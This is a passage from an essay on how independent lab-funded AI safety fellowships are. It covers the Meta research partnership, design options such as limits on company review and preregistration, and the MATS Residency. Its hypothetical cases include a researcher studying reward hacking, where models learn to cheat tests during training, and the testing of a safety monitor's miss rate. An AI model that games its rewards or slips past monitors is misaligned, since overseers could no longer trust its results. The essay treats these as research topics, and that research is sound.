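They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used such data, and that another team in the project had a different version of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. A fellow who has never worked at a lab has the same difficulty, because she can't request a log she doesn't know exists.

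Meta also influenced the order of the papers by suggesting that the team finish the experiments first. Meta's researchers had thought the experiments least likely to show large effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not the problem. Wagner pointed out an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics had agreed to the order. But the team could have started with a broad study of the information people saw on Facebook, and that study's lead author needed the publication to get tenure.

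Clegg then described the results in a way that the journal *Science* disputed, and Wagner agreed with *Science*. The academics had their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. A newcomer on a four-month stipend has no such team, and she lives on the company's money, so she can't refuse it. Wagner noted that researchers in many places could not afford to work unpaid as these academics did. Fellowships need a way to pay people without making them depend on the company they study.

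### Design options

The simplest improvement would be to restrict the company's review to security and confidentiality and set a time limit on it. Good Publication Practice, a set of guidelines for company-sponsored medical research, allows a slightly broader review. As Springer Healthcare Plus' *How to Publish Research* summarizes it, the sponsor has a right to timely review for accuracy, regulatory requirements and intellectual property, while the authors control the content. All authors should be able to see the comments. Engineers may need more than 30 days to repair a dangerous flaw, so the agreement could allow a longer delay for a specific flaw, until the company fixes it or 90 days pass. Somebody outside the company would have to settle disputes over what counts as a security matter.

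A mentor from outside the company gives a fellow an independent reference and someone to consult when the company mentor wants a softer conclusion. But mentors are in short supply. At two hours a week for 17 weeks, 100 fellows would need 3,400 hours of mentoring, or about two people's full-time work for a year. An outside mentor may also be unable to see confidential material, and two mentors can give a fellow conflicting advice on a short project.

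An outside panel could admit qualified critics whom a lab's own staff might pass over. In the Meta studies, the company worked with academics who already had links to an earlier data-sharing project, and Wagner said they could be called pre-vetted. But a panel cannot admit critics who never apply, and it can admit someone no mentor wants to work with. The panel could choose the cohort first and let mentors and fellows match afterwards, with an outside mentor for any fellow who remains unmatched.

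Pooled funding would solve the problem Wagner raised about unpaid work. Several companies and foundations would pay into one fund, and an independent body would pay the fellows, so no single company could cut off a fellow who criticized it. This works less well if every contributor is a lab, because a finding that hurts the whole industry hurts them all. Companies may also contribute less when they can't choose the research. The fund's managers would need contributors to commit for several years, because otherwise a company could punish the fund by leaving.

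Preregistration makes it harder to redefine success once the results are in. Before testing the monitor, Mara could record that she will run 200 trials and consider any miss rate above 20 percent a failure. If the monitor then missed 30 percent, she would find it hard to describe that as room for improvement. A public register would also reveal projects whose results are never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook about an attempt to reduce hate speech that failed or backfired, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts came before the success it did publish.

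A registered plan can still favor the sponsor. One of the Meta experiments found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. If leaving had no effect, the chance of a difference at least that large was 1.5 percent, well below the usual limit of 5 percent. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised that chance to 7.6 percent, and the paper reported the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had used a limit of 10 percent in earlier research on its benefits to users' well-being. Under that limit, the result would have been significant. A company can also try several designs privately and register the one that suits it. For exploratory work, where the question changes every week, a short dated record of each change is more realistic than a fixed plan.

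Fellows can disclose a sponsor's role in detail, rather than in a line of thanks, with almost no effort. According to Springer Healthcare Plus, Good Publication Practice calls for a written agreement before work on a paper begins, covering confidentiality and any embargo on data. It also calls for disclosure of the sponsor's part in the review. Mara could add to her paper that the company paid her, proposed the topic, reviewed the draft for 21 days and removed two examples of attacks. Readers would learn more from this than from the company's name alone. However, disclosure doesn't change what anyone studies, and some readers may dismiss a sound paper because of it.

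Bridge grants pay fellows for a while after the program if they have no job. A twelve-week grant at Anthropic's stipend rate would be $46,200. If 30 of 100 fellows needed one, the total would be about $1.4 million, or 11 percent of what 100 fellows cost in stipends and compute. An outside body should hold the money, since a company that pays the grants itself could refuse one to a critic. In the earlier example, the lab job paid Mara $100,000 more than her next-best option, which made a gentler paper worth $10,000 to her. The grant would shrink that difference to about $54,000 in the first year, and the gentler paper would still be worth about $5,400 to her.

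The time limit, preregistration and disclosure would make fellows' papers more trustworthy, but unless fellows can also propose their own projects, those papers would still mostly cover topics the lab already favors.

### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency, a current program, starts from the researcher's own question. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits for 6 to 24 months, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The salary is about $3,000 to $5,500 a week, which is competitive with Anthropic's $3,850, and the residency lasts much longer. MATS takes up to 30 residents a year in London, Berkeley and Washington.

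MATS residents follow one of three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, Anchor is for researchers with a long-term agenda, and Incubation is for those who want to start a new line of research or an organization. Applicants submit their own plan. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* lists the areas MATS is most excited about but does not limit applicants to them. MATS tells shortlisted applicants beforehand who will be on the interview panel. It also asks what they would do without a place, which anyone needs to know to judge whether a fellowship adds people to the field.

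The residency's advisors come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and government institutes. MATS calls them "a resource, not a line of oversight". That is hard to reconcile with MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, which puts them on the panel that reviews each resident's progress. They can give input on admission and recommend whether MATS should continue its support. Reviews typically follow each 12-week block, so a two-year resident has about eight. MATS runs the program and makes the decisions, but a resident investigating Anthropic would have good reason to ask that no Anthropic employee review the work. MATS's public terms include no rule for such conflicts.

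Judged by the seven steps, the residency does clearly better than the lab-run fellowships on choice of topic. It does somewhat better on selection, because MATS's own staff choose the residents. Like the labs, MATS does not disclose the agreement, who legally owns the code, or what happens to negative results. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* asks Incubation residents to submit a plan at admission that covers publication policy and dangerous information, so the researcher at least proposes the rules. After the term, residents get four to eight weeks of light research support, and those on the Bridge track get help finding a job. MATS does not mention further pay.

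### Three decisions

Ilan, a hypothetical software engineer, wants to study how models learn to cheat during training. He suspects that developers encourage cheating when they reward a model for passing tests without checking how it passed. He first needs to decide whether he is asking if this kind of reward can teach a model to cheat, or if it taught a particular company's next model to cheat. He can study the first question by training a small open-weight model himself, but for the second he needs the company's internal training records.

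For the general version, suppose he compares three kinds of reward and trains five models with each, at a made-up $1,500 per model. The 15 runs would cost $22,500, within the compute budget of either main lab-run fellowship or a technical place at MATS. An Anthropic mentor who has watched real training runs could save him weeks, so he should accept an offer from Anthropic if the contract limits Anthropic's review and lets him keep his data. He needs the trained models as well as the code, because without them nobody can check when the cheating began.

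If Anthropic will not put those two terms in writing, he should prefer an outside program with a lab mentor. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream whose topics include reward hacking (the technical name for this kind of cheating) and deliberately corrupted training data. Most projects there fit into a mentor's ongoing research, so he would still have to find a mentor who wants his question answered, but his stipend would come from MATS.

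No available fellowship suits the second version, since neither lab promises its fellows internal access. Ilan would do better to learn the methods on open models and then apply to an organization such as METR or Apollo, whose staff have examined labs' systems from inside. This answer could change if a lab promised in writing to give him the training records.

Mara originally wanted to know whether a lab had kept its published safety promises. For that she needs public documents, interviews and time, and hardly any compute. A lab-run fellowship gives her little she can use, and its confidentiality rules might later prevent her from publishing something she could have learned elsewhere. She should decline it, even if the contract is good.

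By refusing, she gives up about $18,600 over 12 weeks, because MATS pays about $1,550 a week less than Anthropic by the earlier estimate, which counts housing and meals. The lab term also lasts four months, so she would need other income for the remaining weeks. Savings or an independent grant could cover that gap for some people, but not for everyone with a family to support.

The governance and strategy tracks at outside programs suit Mara better, provided her mentor doesn't work at the company she is studying. GovAI accepted applications for its summer 2027 fellowships until November 22, 2026, according to Larkin. The MATS Residency next opens in March 2027, and a physicist with a good plan might qualify for the Bridge track. Before publishing, Mara should send the company her factual claims and give it two weeks to correct errors, but she should not give it the right to approve her conclusions.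 If the company's staff refuse to speak to her, she can still compare its promises with its public record and say which ones she could not check.

A funder with $3 million for one year could pay for places at MATS or for outsiders to work inside a lab. A technical place at MATS costs up to about $63,000 in stipend and compute. If housing, travel, staff and mentors add $37,000, the money would cover 30 places of 12 weeks each. Five experienced investigators inside a lab, at an assumed $400,000 each including overheads, would cost $2 million. Computing for two investigations, each using as much as the one into the Hugging Face incident, would add $800,000, leaving $200,000 for lawyers.

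Thirty newcomers would probably produce more papers than five investigators, and some would stay in the field for decades. The investigators might find a danger that none of the newcomers could see, but only if a lab gives them access. Before paying for the investigators, the funder should therefore ask the lab for a signed agreement that guarantees access for a fixed period, the right to publish the main conclusions without approval, and the right to list every request the lab refused. With such an agreement, funding the investigators is the better use of the money, because few other people could do that work.

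Without a signed agreement from a company, the funder should pay for 27 fellowship places outside the labs now and keep $300,000 for negotiations. Before paying, it should make sure that the program has enough mentors. It should also reserve some places for research on the labs' conduct, which lab mentors seldom propose. If no company has signed after a year, the funder can spend what remains of the $300,000 on up to three more fellows.
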